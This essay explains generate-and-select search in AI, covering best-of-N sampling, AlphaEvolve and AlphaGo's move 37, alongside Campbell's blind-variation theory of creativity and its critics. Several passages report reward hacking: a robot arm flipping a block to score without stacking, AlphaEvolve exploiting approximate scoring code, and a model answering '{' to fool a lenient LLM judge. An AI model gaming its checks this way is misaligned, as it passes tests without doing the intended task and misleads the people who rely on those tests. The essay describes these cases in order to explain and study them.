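# Generate-and-Select Search as a Source of Unanticipated AI Strategies

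## What generate-and-select search is

Generate-and-select search solves problems by having one process propose many candidate solutions and another select which to keep. Much of current AI works this way. For example, a language model writes a hundred versions of a program, and a set of tests identifies one that runs correctly. A Go program looks at many possible moves and plays the one that seems most likely to win. The idea also has a history outside computing, most notably in the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory that new knowledge comes from blind variation followed by selection.

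People who build generate-and-select systems specify how to score an answer but not what the answer should be, so the search can return something they never had in mind. This is sometimes a better solution than any they knew of, and sometimes a useless one that scores highly because of a flaw in the scoring rule.

### Generator and selector

The *generator* produces candidates, and can be a language model, a rule for mutating designs, or a person. The *selector* determines which candidates to keep, and can be a test, a proof checker, a score that a model has learned from examples, or a human judge. A selector that gives each candidate only a yes or no is a *verifier*.

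AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding algorithms and mathematical constructions, explicitly separates generation from selection. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) describes the generator as a language model that rewrites computer programs. The selector is a fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, that runs each program and returns a number. Suppose the task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. The selector can count the links and subtract a penalty for every forbidden loop, so it doesn't have to contain any instructions for building a good network.

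Generate-and-select search uses scoring code to choose among candidates. This is much of its appeal, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It is also the method's weak point, because anything the user wanted but did not write into the scoring code has no effect on which candidates survive.

### One round of best-of-N

The simplest form of the search is *best-of-N*. Suppose a user gives a language model a hard mathematics problem and sets the *sampling budget*, N, at 100. The model writes 100 complete answers, each without seeing the others. The answers differ because the model picks each successive piece of text at random, weighted by probabilities it has learned. The selector scores all 100, and the system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest. If the selector is a verifier, it may accept several answers, and the system can return one of those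 at random. The model does not change during the search.

The selector can take many forms. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard form to Cobbe and colleagues, who had a model write many solutions to mathematical problems and used a second, trained model to rank them. AlphaCode, an early system for writing code, sampled a large number of programs, filtered and clustered them by how they behaved, and submitted only a small set. Other systems have no separate judge and return the most common answer. This works if the model's mistakes vary, but if it makes the same mistake most of the time, the system returns that mistake.

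A round of best-of-N can fail in two ways. The 100 candidates may include no correct answer, in which case no selector can help, or they may include one that the selector doesn't pick. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct, whether or not the selector picks it. A claim that a model can solve a problem "within 10,000 samples" is usually about coverage, so readers can infer little from it about the answer a user would get. Niu and colleagues point out that a larger budget N increases coverage but improves the final answer only when the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

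### Repeating the round

In *iterated search*, the candidates that survive one round shape the next, whereas in best-of-N no candidate influences any other. Evolutionary search keeps a population of the better-scoring candidates and has the generator alter them to make new ones, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Tree search generates and scores unfinished solutions, such as the next few moves of a game, and spends more effort on the branches that have scored well so far. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the generator itself, so that it becomes more likely to produce the kinds of candidate that scored well.

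*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a small reinforcement-learning experiment in which a full run repeated the generate-and-select round for 300 steps. At each step, a language model wrote eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems, 256 in all. A second language model compared the answers with a reference solution and marked them right or wrong, and these marks were the only reward. The training procedure then shifted the first model towards the answers that had done better than the rest of their group of eight. The model generating the answers therefore changed slightly from the first step on, which is the main reason results about best-of-N do not carry over directly to training.

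### New, unanticipated, unintended

Discussions of surprising AI behaviour tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

A solution is *new to the world* if nobody had found it before. Most of what search returns is not new in this sense. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one. One of its constructions, for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, turned out to match a published one almost everywhere, although nobody had explicitly given the system the paper containing it.

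An *unanticipated strategy* is one that the designers did not foresee, whether or not they welcome it. A solution can be new without being unanticipated. For example, one of the 67 problems concerns an unknown constant. Any explicit function of a certain kind gives an upper bound on the constant, and better functions give tighter bounds. AlphaEvolve found a function that gave a tighter bound than the one in the literature. The function was new, but the mathematicians had asked for a function with a better score.

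An *unintended strategy* satisfies the selector but not the purpose the selector was meant to serve. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. A *loophole* is a flaw in a selector that allows such a strategy, and *reward hacking* is getting a high score through a loophole. AlphaEvolve also hacked its reward when its scoring code checked a condition only approximately.

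Designers can anticipate a strategy they don't intend. Lyu and colleagues knew before training that some of their judge models would accept a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. One judge did so for 63% of the problems they tried. When a language model learns to answer with a brace under such a judge, the strategy is unintended, but it was anticipated and is not new.

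Whether a behaviour is "unintended" also depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that finding a loophole is a good sign if the aim is to test how well a learning algorithm pursues whatever objective it has. It is a failure only if the aim is to get the blocks stacked. They place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum, according to how correctly the designers specified the task, and concede that they have no objective way to separate the two. This hardly matters in the Lego case, where the purpose is plain, but it matters more when the designers have never said exactly what they want.

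### Move 37

The usual example of a strategy that was unanticipated but wanted comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a familiar shape that AlphaGo played farther from the edge of the board than players normally do. One commentator took it for a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who was advising the AlphaGo team, said he had never seen a human play the move.

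The designers had not foreseen the move either. According to a Wired article that circulates under the title *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), David Silver, who led the project, knew no more than the spectators during the game and checked the program's calculations afterwards. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Google published the same figure after the match, and also gave it for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so a human also found a good move that was rated improbable.

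How did a search that uses such probabilities to decide where to look arrive at a move with so low a one? Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, had published the design in January, using the version that beat Fan Hui. A *policy network*, which had learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, gives every legal move a prior probability, P. This is the generator's part. The program then runs a large number of simulated continuations. At each position in a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

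Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + visits).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, and "visits" counts how often the search has tried the move. The evaluations act as the selector and come from two sources, a *value network* that estimates who will win from a given position and quick simulated games played to the end. The value network learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, so human opinion about which moves are respectable did not directly affect the evaluation.

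Early in the search the bonus u dominates, and the program looks at the moves a human would play. But a move's bonus shrinks each time the search revisits it, while the bonus of an untried move stays the same. If the policy network rates one move at 50% and another at one in 10,000, the first move's bonus falls to the level of the second's after 4,999 visits. After that, other things being equal, the search tries the second move. If the evaluations of a move it has tried are good, Q rises, the search returns to the move more often, and the prior matters less. At the end AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

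This fits what Michael Redmond, a professional player who was commentating on the match, told the American Go E-Journal the next day. He said a programmer had found in the files that the move was "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" until the analysis of variations made it the first choice. Redmond added that he did not fully understand the mechanics, so his account is better treated as a rough description of the search.

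The one-in-10,000 figure was an estimate of how likely a human player was to make the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to make it or how many attempts the program needed to find it. The search took its prior from a network trained to imitate human players. Silver and colleagues also had a second policy network, strengthened through self-play, that played better when neither network used search. They still chose the human-imitating network to guide the search because it gave better results there, presumably, they thought, because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves.

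Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, is less impressed. In the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, he reports that stronger programs' evaluations of the position change little around that point of the game, and that they rate other moves about equally good. That analysis is better evidence of the move's worth than a retrospective by the head of the company that made AlphaGo. The same developer reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. In 2016 a model of human play gave it one in 10,000, but it is an obvious candidate for a network with more experience of the game. A strategy is therefore unanticipated only relative to a particular forecaster at a particular date.

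The move was still consistent with what AlphaGo's makers intended, because they wanted the program to win games of Go under the ordinary rules and the move helped it do that. Go has a better selector than most other tasks because its rules settle who has won and winning is the whole purpose.

### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical case, a generator writes programs for a difficult task and a verifier tests them. Each program is drawn independently and is one of three kinds. A sound solution does what the designers want. A loophole solution passes the tests by exploiting a gap in them, without doing what the designers want. Any other program is a failure.

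| Kind of candidate | Probability in one draw | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Loophole solution | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Failure | all other draws | 0% |

The middle column gives the generator's *propensity* for each kind of candidate. The last column gives the share of each kind that the verifier accepts, which for the two kinds of wrong candidate is its *false-positive rate*. This verifier is quite good by ordinary standards. It rejects every plain failure and only one in ten sound solutions. However, the designers see only which programs passed, and they can't tell from a pass which row of the table the program belongs to.

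Lyu and colleagues multiply the two columns, propensity and acceptance rate, together and then by the number of draws. The result, which they call *exposure*, measures how often the search both produces a kind of candidate and rewards it. Exposure is zero for a gap in the tests that the generator never hits, however wide the gap, and for a common error that the tests always catch.

The result of such a search depends on three things. The first is what sampling can reach, that is, whether more draws, or more varied ones, will find a sound solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts, and what happens when the true rate is far lower or zero. The second is which candidates the selector accepts. The third is what anyone can forecast, because designers seldom have the table and may not know before the search runs that it has a middle row.

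## The view that discovery is blind variation plus selection

In his 1960 article "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes", the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that creative thinking works like every other process that produces knowledge. He thought that one mechanism generates variations without foresight about which will succeed, and another keeps the ones that do. Psychologists call the theory *BVSR*, after the title. If Campbell was right, a program that proposes candidates and scores them carries out explicitly the same process that scientists carry out in their heads.

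### Why a real gain in knowledge has to be blind

Campbell repeated the core of the argument in an essay that *Evolution and Cognition* published in 1997, after his death. He starts from the enormous growth in knowledge about the world between a virus-like ancestor and a modern physicist. No one supplied any of that knowledge ready-made. An organism or person that foresaw a result would be using knowledge it already had, so the result would not be a gain. Real gains must therefore come from exploring beyond "the limits of foresight or prescience", which is what Campbell means by *blind*. The explorations that succeeded began as blindly as those that failed, and differed only in how well they turned out to suit the environment.

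Blind variation plus selection needs a source of variation (the generator), a consistent way of selecting (the selector), and a way of preserving what is selected. Campbell saw the same arrangement in natural selection, in an animal's trial-and-error learning, and in the immune system, which produces many kinds of molecule and then mass-produces those that happen to disable a toxin.

People solve most problems without physically trying everything. Campbell explained this by proposing that they run *thought trials*, in which they vary ideas mentally and test them against a mental model of the world instead of the environment itself. He claimed that such shortcuts contain wisdom gained through earlier blind variation and selection, and that anyone who uses them is still varying blindly at some level.

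*The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, illustrates the idea with a puzzle from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A rectangle lies inside a circle, with one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal between the other two corners. The answer is obvious once one imagines the second diagonal, which is a radius because it runs from the centre to the circumference. A rectangle's diagonals are equal, so the first is also as long as the radius. Köhler wondered why anyone thinks of drawing the second diagonal before knowing what it will show. Cziko suggests that the brain tries one way of seeing the figure after another until it recognises one that works. Knowing geometry narrows the possibilities, but if it picked out the right one in advance, there would be no problem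 to solve. Cziko's evidence is fairly thin, since he mostly invites readers to remember their own struggle with the figure.

### Blind does not mean random

*Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of Cziko's book, describes a thief with a stolen bank card who has to find its four-digit code. The thief can start at 0000 and work up to 9999. This search is completely blind, because a failed attempt gives no clue to where the right number lies, even though the order of the guesses is not random.

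Critics often missed this distinction, and so did Simonton, the theory's best-known defender. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), a review of the theory's history, he says he was wrong to equate blind variations with random ones in his earlier work and to call the theory Darwinian. Campbell had required neither, and he later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new word never caught on. The confusion still affects experiments. Malthouse and colleagues tested in 2022 whether exposure to randomness makes people more creative and found no effect, but Simonton replies that the theory never predicted one.

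A harder objection is that people seldom search like the thief. They have hunches, rules of thumb and years of training. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's answer to a version of this objection, from his discussion of the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program by Herbert Simon and colleagues. One of the program's rules kept any step that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove and discarded any step that made it less similar. Campbell called the rule a partial truth that somebody had already found. It shortened the search, but it did not explain how the program found anything new, because the program still had to try the steps that the rule allowed. The rule also excluded roundabout proofs that begin by moving away from the goal.

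AlphaGo's policy network likewise encoded partial knowledge, learned from human games. This knowledge shortened the search but does not explain move 37, because the network assigned that move a low probability.

*The Principle of Blind Variation* explains the hunches and rules as Campbell's followers usually do, as the remembered results of earlier trial and error. This may well be true, but the paper presents it as a postulate. The explanation also moves the blindness into the past. It applies equally well to a chemist whose training leaves three compounds to test and to one left with three million, although their positions are very different.

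Campbell had several predecessors and allies. The philosopher Alexander Bain wrote in 1855, four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, that an inventor's only hope is to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation appeared at almost the same time as Campbell's theory. Daniel Dennett later wrote that thinkers can climb on the "scaffolding" of earlier results but have no "skyhooks" to lift them straight to the answer. Cziko extended the theory furthest, applying it to antibodies, brain development and computer programs.

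### Simonton's formula

Campbell never defined blindness precisely, and he did not define creativity at all. Simonton does both with three numbers between 0 and 1, which describe an idea from its creator's point of view:

- *p* is the probability that the creator thinks of the idea at the outset. An idea that comes to mind at once has p = 1, and one that comes only after a long delay has p near 0.
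- *u* is the idea's utility, or how far it turns out to meet the requirements.
- *v* is how much the creator knew about that utility beforehand, from ignorance (0) through an educated guess (0.5) to full expertise (1).

An original idea has a low p and a surprising one has a low v. The two can come apart. A random-number generator is as likely to produce 9999999999 as 5446322662, but only the first would make anyone suspect a fault. From the three numbers Simonton derives:

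creativity: c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness: s = p × u × v

blindness: 1 − v

The formula for creativity multiplies its terms, so an idea that is wholly unoriginal, useless or obvious scores zero whatever its other values are. The table applies the formulas to the extreme cases he distinguishes and to his two worked examples.

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness | Blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
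| Routine method, such as the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Known dead end, such as a discarded theory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obvious idea that unexpectedly fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle tinkering that leads nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ideal discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First worked example | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
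| Second worked example | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the first worked example, the idea is highly original and nearly as useful as it could be, and the creator had a reasonable hunch that it would work. Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, which Simonton rounds to 0.41. The hunch alone halves the score. In the second, creativity and sightedness are both 0.25. He uses this example to answer critics who treat "blind" and "guided" as opposites, since the idea is partly both. No choice of p, u and v raises both scores above 0.25 at once.

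The formula makes blindness a condition of creativity. Since (1 − p) × u can never exceed 1, c can never exceed 1 − v. The more a creator knows in advance about whether an idea will work, the less creative the idea can be and the less a test can reveal. Once a test has confirmed a discovery, p and v rise towards 1, and the idea becomes routine. A low v also means the creator could not have forecast which idea would succeed.

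It is less clear that the numbers measure anything. Simonton plots creativity against sightedness for 10,000 hypothetical combinations. The most creative ones have low sightedness, but so do many worthless ones, and he concludes that creators must generate and test to tell them apart. The plot uses no data from people, so it only shows what the formulas already imply. The definitions have also changed. In 2013 he defined blindness as 1 − s, which would give the second example a blindness of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The formulas are probably most useful for distinguishing things that people confuse, such as expertise and a lucky guess.

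### The equal-odds rule

In 1985 Simonton applied the theory to finished works, such as scientific papers and musical compositions, because they are easier to count than thoughts. This led to the *equal-odds rule*, under which creators who produce more works have more successful ones, but the proportion that succeed stays the same. If one paper in 20 becomes influential, a scientist who writes 100 can expect five influential ones, and a scientist who writes 200 can expect ten.

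Independent draws from an unchanging generator behave this way. If a language model writes a sound program once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts will produce about ten, and the success rate will not improve along the way.

Most of the eminent people whose careers Simonton studied fitted the rule. Jung and colleagues (2015) tested it in the laboratory in *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*. Participants had to think of many examples of something, or many uses for it, and the researchers assessed the creativity and originality of the responses. People who produced more ideas tended to produce better ones. However, this supports only half of the rule. It does not show that the hit rate is flat, because someone whose rate falls as they produce more can still end up with more hits.

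Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) devised a sharper test in *Strict Equal Odds*. They calculated how much the number of hits per person would vary by luck alone if everyone had the same hit rate, and compared this with the variation in published data on brainstorming, scientific productivity and *divergent thinking*, the kind of task Jung's group used. More variation than this suggests that some people have higher hit rates than others, which the ordinary rule allows. Significantly less variation is strong evidence against the rule. Forthmann and colleagues conclude that the rule is valuable as a baseline, which is a weaker claim than calling it a law.

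Simonton lists direct challenges to the rule by Kozbelt (2008), Hass and Weisberg (2009), and Forthmann, Szardenings and Dumas (2021). He accepts from the last of these that he was wrong to assume that a rising number of hits and a constant hit rate are equivalent. Ability can matter even where a chance model fits the data well. In one such dataset, Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke (2025) found that working memory capacity explained about 21% of the variance in people's originality.

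Simonton now says that the rule should not count as evidence for or against BVSR. A published paper contains many ideas, all of which the author has already selected, and other people judge whether the paper is a hit. Campbell's theory was about the raw ideas that exist before any of this selection. The point is fair, but accepting it means setting aside the theory's best-known numerical evidence as well as the evidence against it.

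### Is the theory true by definition?

If an idea counts as creative only when its creator did not know it would work, then "creative ideas are blind" is true by definition. Simonton admits that his derivation makes the theory look like a tautology. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner had raised a related complaint in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (2010), which separates several meanings of "blind". She argues that one common defence of the analogy with evolution succeeds only by making the analogy trivial, and that the two sides disagree more about how to interpret the facts than about the facts themselves.

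Simonton's slides, *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), separate a philosophical proposition from a psychological hypothesis, which seems the right division. The proposition follows from the definitions, while the hypothesis is about what creative people actually do and could be false. Simonton predicts that they will usually produce many useless ideas before a good one, that their ideas will not steadily improve from one attempt to the next, and that they will often return to an idea they had put aside. He interprets sketches by Picasso and records of Edison's work as fitting these predictions, though other psychologists dispute his interpretations. He concedes that single cases cannot settle the matter and asks for a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. He says the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if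 highly creative people typically got their best ideas at the first attempt.

That is a real test, but nobody had carried it out when he wrote. He also counts someone who succeeds with a lucky first guess, or gives up after one failure, as an instance of BVSR, even though neither case shows the predicted pattern. A study would have to establish what people knew before each attempt, and notebooks often don't record this.

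Campbell's broader claim, that *every* gain in fit between a system and its environment comes from blind variation and selection, is easier to contradict. Cziko, who defends the theory, nevertheless gives counterexamples. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and file it to shape using the marks the lock leaves, without trying a range of keys. *Backpropagation*, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates from each error how to adjust the network, instead of trying many changes and keeping the best. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every such process works by selection. He still thinks selection is needed to produce really new knowledge and to explain where methods like backpropagation came from.

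### Sutton's case against generative AI

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, applied a version of the theory to current AI in his 2026 talk "AI Creativity and Discovery". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. He finds these steps in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

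Sutton argues that generative models that learn only by *supervised learning*, learning to reproduce examples, lack the second step. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) notes that he called this claim "new and possibly controversial". He says such a model's good output is usually good because it resembles the training material. New output departs from that material, and the model cannot distinguish improvements from other departures. It may well produce a valuable idea, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

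In best-of-N terms, Sutton grants that the model may have coverage but objects that it has no selector. Adding one solves the problem, whether it is a person choosing the best of several images or a program checking whether a proof is valid or a position is checkmate. Sutton therefore exempts several systems, which he calls "capable of true creativity and true discovery". The Decoder lists them as AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, AlphaFold for protein structures, AlphaProof for mathematics, the coding agent Claude Code, and GT Sophy, which races simulated cars.

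These exemptions narrow the claim considerably. The Context argues that they undo the part about language models, which seems right, because Claude Code is a language model with tools that let it run programs and see whether they work. AlphaFold is an awkward case for a different reason, because it learned mainly from protein structures already determined by experiment. Sutton criticizes models that do not evaluate their own output when someone uses them. His argument therefore shows that a component that evaluates output is necessary, but does little to settle whether a language model can be part of a system that has one.

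Another reply is that training already builds evaluation into the model. Reinforcement learning, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, goes through variation, evaluation and retention before anyone uses the model. Developers now train the leading language models partly this way, so Sutton's description fits few of them. A model trained this way may give a good answer at the first attempt, with nobody checking it, because earlier selection has made good answers more likely.

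Drawing on Campbell's second claim about shortcuts, Sutton could reply that what the model gained in training is wisdom from earlier trials. In Simonton's terms, this wisdom raises v for problems like those in the training, where a first answer may need no test. When v is still low, the answer has to be tested. The model can sometimes do this itself, by trying an approach within a long answer and abandoning it when it fails, but then it is no longer the kind of model Sutton was describing.

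Sutton also thinks that training supplies too little variation. According to The Decoder, he argues that most of a neural network's variation comes from the random settings it starts with, and that networks can gradually lose their ability to learn. Cziko had noticed a similar problem in the networks of the 1990s. Backpropagation could leave a network stuck with a mediocre solution, and the usual remedy was to restart with new random settings, which is itself blind variation and selection. Sutton would like a system to keep renewing parts of its structure while it learns, testing the new parts and discarding those that do not help.

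## The view that discovery depends on guided ideas

Campbell's critics agree that people have to test their ideas, but dispute that people generate them blindly. Someone working on a problem already knows something about it, and the critics argue that this knowledge makes useful ideas more likely to come to mind than useless ones. They call this *guided variation*. If they are right, much of the success that Campbell attributed to selection comes from the generator.

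Maria Kronfeldner's *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* brings together several arguments that discovery depends on guided ideas. The psychologist Robert Sternberg cited studies in which experts did better than novices on problems that needed more or less creative solutions. Subrata Dasgupta described three historical discoveries in which earlier knowledge shaped the new idea. The philosopher Paul Thagard pointed out that his computer model of creativity, like other such programs, needed constraints to keep it from producing mostly nonsense. Robert Weisberg and other psychologists explain creative ideas as the combined effect of many mental processes, such as memory and analogy, most of which also occur in everyday thinking.

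Not all of this counts against Campbell. Experts might beat novices because they are better at rejecting bad ideas, which would be an advantage in selection rather than generation. Simonton also replied to Dasgupta that a few historical cases cannot show how creativity usually works. The two sides need an agreed account of what would count as "blind", and this is Kronfeldner's main contribution.

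### What "blind" can mean

Kronfeldner separates three properties that people on both sides had called "blindness", often without saying which they meant.

Variation is *random* if all variants are equally likely. Genetic mutation is not random in this sense, because some parts of a genome mutate more often than others and ultraviolet light raises the rate.

Variation is *undirected* if a variant's usefulness has no influence on its chance of occurring. This is what biologists mean when they call mutation blind. Suppose a gene has two forms, A and B, and A mutates into B more often than B mutates into A. The mutation is still undirected unless this happens because B is fitter.

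Variation is *unjustified*, the word Campbell later preferred to "blind", if nobody knows in advance whether the variant will work.

Kronfeldner considers an idea guided if the factors that select it also influence its production. Generation and selection are then *coupled*, either weakly or strongly. If the coupling were total, every variant would be good and selection would be unnecessary. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who proposed a theory of evolution before Darwin, thought organisms adapted in roughly this way.

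| Coupling of generation and selection | Undirected? | Unjustified? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Genetic mutation |
| Partial | No | Yes | A chemist's educated guess |
| Total | No | No | Adaptation as Lamarck imagined it |

Most human ideas belong in the middle row, where they count as blind under one definition but not the other. Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' definition because the dispute concerns an analogy with biological evolution. Defenders who choose their own meaning of "blind" can make the analogy hold no matter how people actually produce ideas.

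### Kekulé's benzene ring

Kronfeldner's main example is August Kekulé, the nineteenth-century German chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kekulé already knew a great deal about chemistry and about how benzene behaves, and this knowledge made some structures more likely to occur to him than others, although popular accounts credit the ring to a dream. The idea was guided because the knowledge he used to judge the ring had also influenced which structures he thought of.

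The coupling was only partial, because Kekulé's knowledge did not dictate the ring and influences outside it also played a part. Kronfeldner thinks such coincidences help explain why a new idea can surprise even the person who has it. Campbell's supporters count them as evidence of blindness, but the critics do not.

Suppose a chemist could draw 1,000 structures for a molecule, only one of them correct. A chemist who knew nothing would be right once in 1,000 proposals. If knowledge keeps the chemist from thinking of 990 wrong structures, one proposal in ten will be right. These proposals are guided, because the knowledge that would have rejected the 990 structures prevented the chemist from proposing them, but they are still unjustified, because nine in ten are wrong. Testing has to identify the correct structure among the remaining ten.

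Kronfeldner concedes that nobody knows what happened in Kekulé's mind, but she treats the case as typical because other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the psychologist Howard Gardner's biographical studies, for example, famous creators usually spent about ten years learning their field before their first important work. Such evidence makes it very likely that knowledge guides people, but neither it nor her test measures how strongly. Knowledge passes the test if it keeps even one absurd structure from coming to mind, so passing shows little more than that there was some guidance.

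Accidental discoveries are harder for Kronfeldner to explain. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin without looking for it. She argues that what he already knew made him more likely to form the hypothesis that he had found something useful. She admits that this argument works only if recognising the discovery counts as forming a hypothesis rather than selecting one. Recognition looks more like selection, in which case the candidate arose by accident and Fleming used his knowledge to select it.

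### Three attempts to reconcile guidance with blindness

Defenders of BVSR mostly accept that knowledge guides people and reply that their theory allows for it. Kronfeldner sorts their replies into three arguments and rejects each for a different reason.

Kronfeldner uses the term *selectionist compatibility* for an argument made by Campbell and Popper. A person with perfect foresight would never need to test an idea, and neither would a mind that copied the truth from its surroundings. People can do neither, and although their guesses may be good, some are wrong, so selection is still necessary. Kronfeldner accepts this argument but objects that it is trivial, because it shows only that people make mistakes, which no critic denies, and does not explain how anyone comes up with an idea.

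*Bias compatibility* is the argument that evolution is guided too. Edward Stein and Peter Lipton pointed out in 1989 that earlier evolution limits what can come next. An animal with half a wing may develop a whole one, but it will not suddenly grow an arm in its place. They thought that a scientist's knowledge is, like the half-wing, a product of earlier selection that restricts later variation.

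Kronfeldner replies that this confuses the effects of past selection with the influence of present selection. When giraffes feed from a tall tree, the tree helps to determine which giraffes survive, but it has no effect on which mutations occur, and it is not a product of selection among giraffes. A scientist's knowledge, by contrast, is both what survived earlier rounds of testing and the standard that new ideas have to meet. Because it also shapes those ideas as they form, generation is coupled to the current selector, which does not happen in biology. This criticism of the analogy seems right. It does not refute Campbell's historical claim that the knowledge originally came from blind trials, but as Kronfeldner notes, the critics were asking about the new hypothesis, not the origin of the old knowledge.

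The last argument, *hidden chaos compatibility*, makes a claim that experiments could disprove. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in 1908 that the unconscious mind blindly combines ideas in large numbers and that only the promising combinations reach awareness. On this account, a person who seems to make one good guess has unconsciously tried many others that failed. Simonton developed this into a psychological theory. Kronfeldner objects that there is too little evidence for it. Poincaré admitted that he had none, and the equal-odds rule, which Simonton once cited in support, concerns only finished works.

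She also cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues on *incubation*, the period when someone has put a problem aside. If people were blindly recombining ideas during the break, a longer break should produce more insights, but it did not. Insights became considerably more likely only when people had first got stuck on the problem and then came across a chance clue during the break. Kronfeldner acknowledges that the experiments do not rule out a hidden search, but they favour a different explanation, in which people who know what they are missing recognise it when they come across it.

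### Ideas that change while someone thinks about them

Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, has a separate objection, to selection as much as to blindness. Natural selection explains how a population changes when its members do not pass on traits they acquire during their lives, such as a tattoo. In *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, Gabora (2011) argues that ideas are different, because a person alters an idea while thinking it through and then paints or writes the altered version. Most of the improvement may take place within one developing idea, without any choice among finished alternatives.

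Each idea also changes the standard for judging the next one, because someone who has tried one approach and disliked it now wants something else. Gabora concludes that no two ideas are judged by the same criteria, so there is no consistent basis for selecting among them. That conclusion is too strong, because a painter can put an old sketch beside a new one and judge both by today's standard. Simonton similarly says that a later sketch often joins the earlier ones without replacing them, which leaves more to choose from.

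Gabora and Kronfeldner also disagree about what Darwinism requires. Gabora holds that a theory of natural selection applies only if variation is close enough to random that its biases are negligible. Otherwise, the biases explain the change rather than selection. Kronfeldner thinks a process can be Darwinian in a broad sense as long as selection still plays some role. Gabora's question about what deserves credit for the change is useful even without her strict answer. In the invented chemistry example, knowledge accounts for a factor of 100 and testing for a factor of ten.

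### Picasso's sketches for Guernica

In response to the critics, Simonton argues that blindness comes in degrees, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind, as his formulas allow. Kronfeldner replies that undirected variation has no degrees, since it means the absence of any coupling. She agrees with the point he wants to make, because being guided falls well short of knowing the answer. In 2005 Simonton proposed dropping the Darwinian language and describing creativity as a "constrained stochastic process", meaning chance within limits, but he later returned to defending BVSR by name.

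Picasso left 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica*, and they show how the same evidence can seem to fit both sides. Gabora recounts that Simonton separated the sketches into 79 images of individual figures and asked people to arrange them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. The participants largely agreed, and their ordering indicated that Picasso had explored dead ends and gone back rather than improving steadily. One sketch, for example, shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder, a scene that does not appear in the painting. Simonton took this as a sign of blindness, reasoning that an artist who could tell which sketches would be useful would not have explored dead ends.

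The critics see the same sketches as the record of a single developing plan. Weisberg and his colleague Richard Hass, and separately Gabora, pointed out that an artist who moves from one part of a painting to another will seem to be backtracking when he is not. Gabora adds that drawing the ladder may have taught Picasso something he needed for the final version, which would make the sketch a step forward even though it resembles the finished painting less than earlier sketches do. She also doubts that other people's judgements of similarity would match Picasso's.

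Gabora's alternative is plausible but no better supported than Simonton's, because the sketches do not record what Picasso expected from each one before he drew it. Even if Picasso did backtrack, this would show only that the sketches were unjustified in Kronfeldner's sense, meaning that he did not know in advance which ones would be useful. It would not show that they were undirected, which is the claim the critics rejected.

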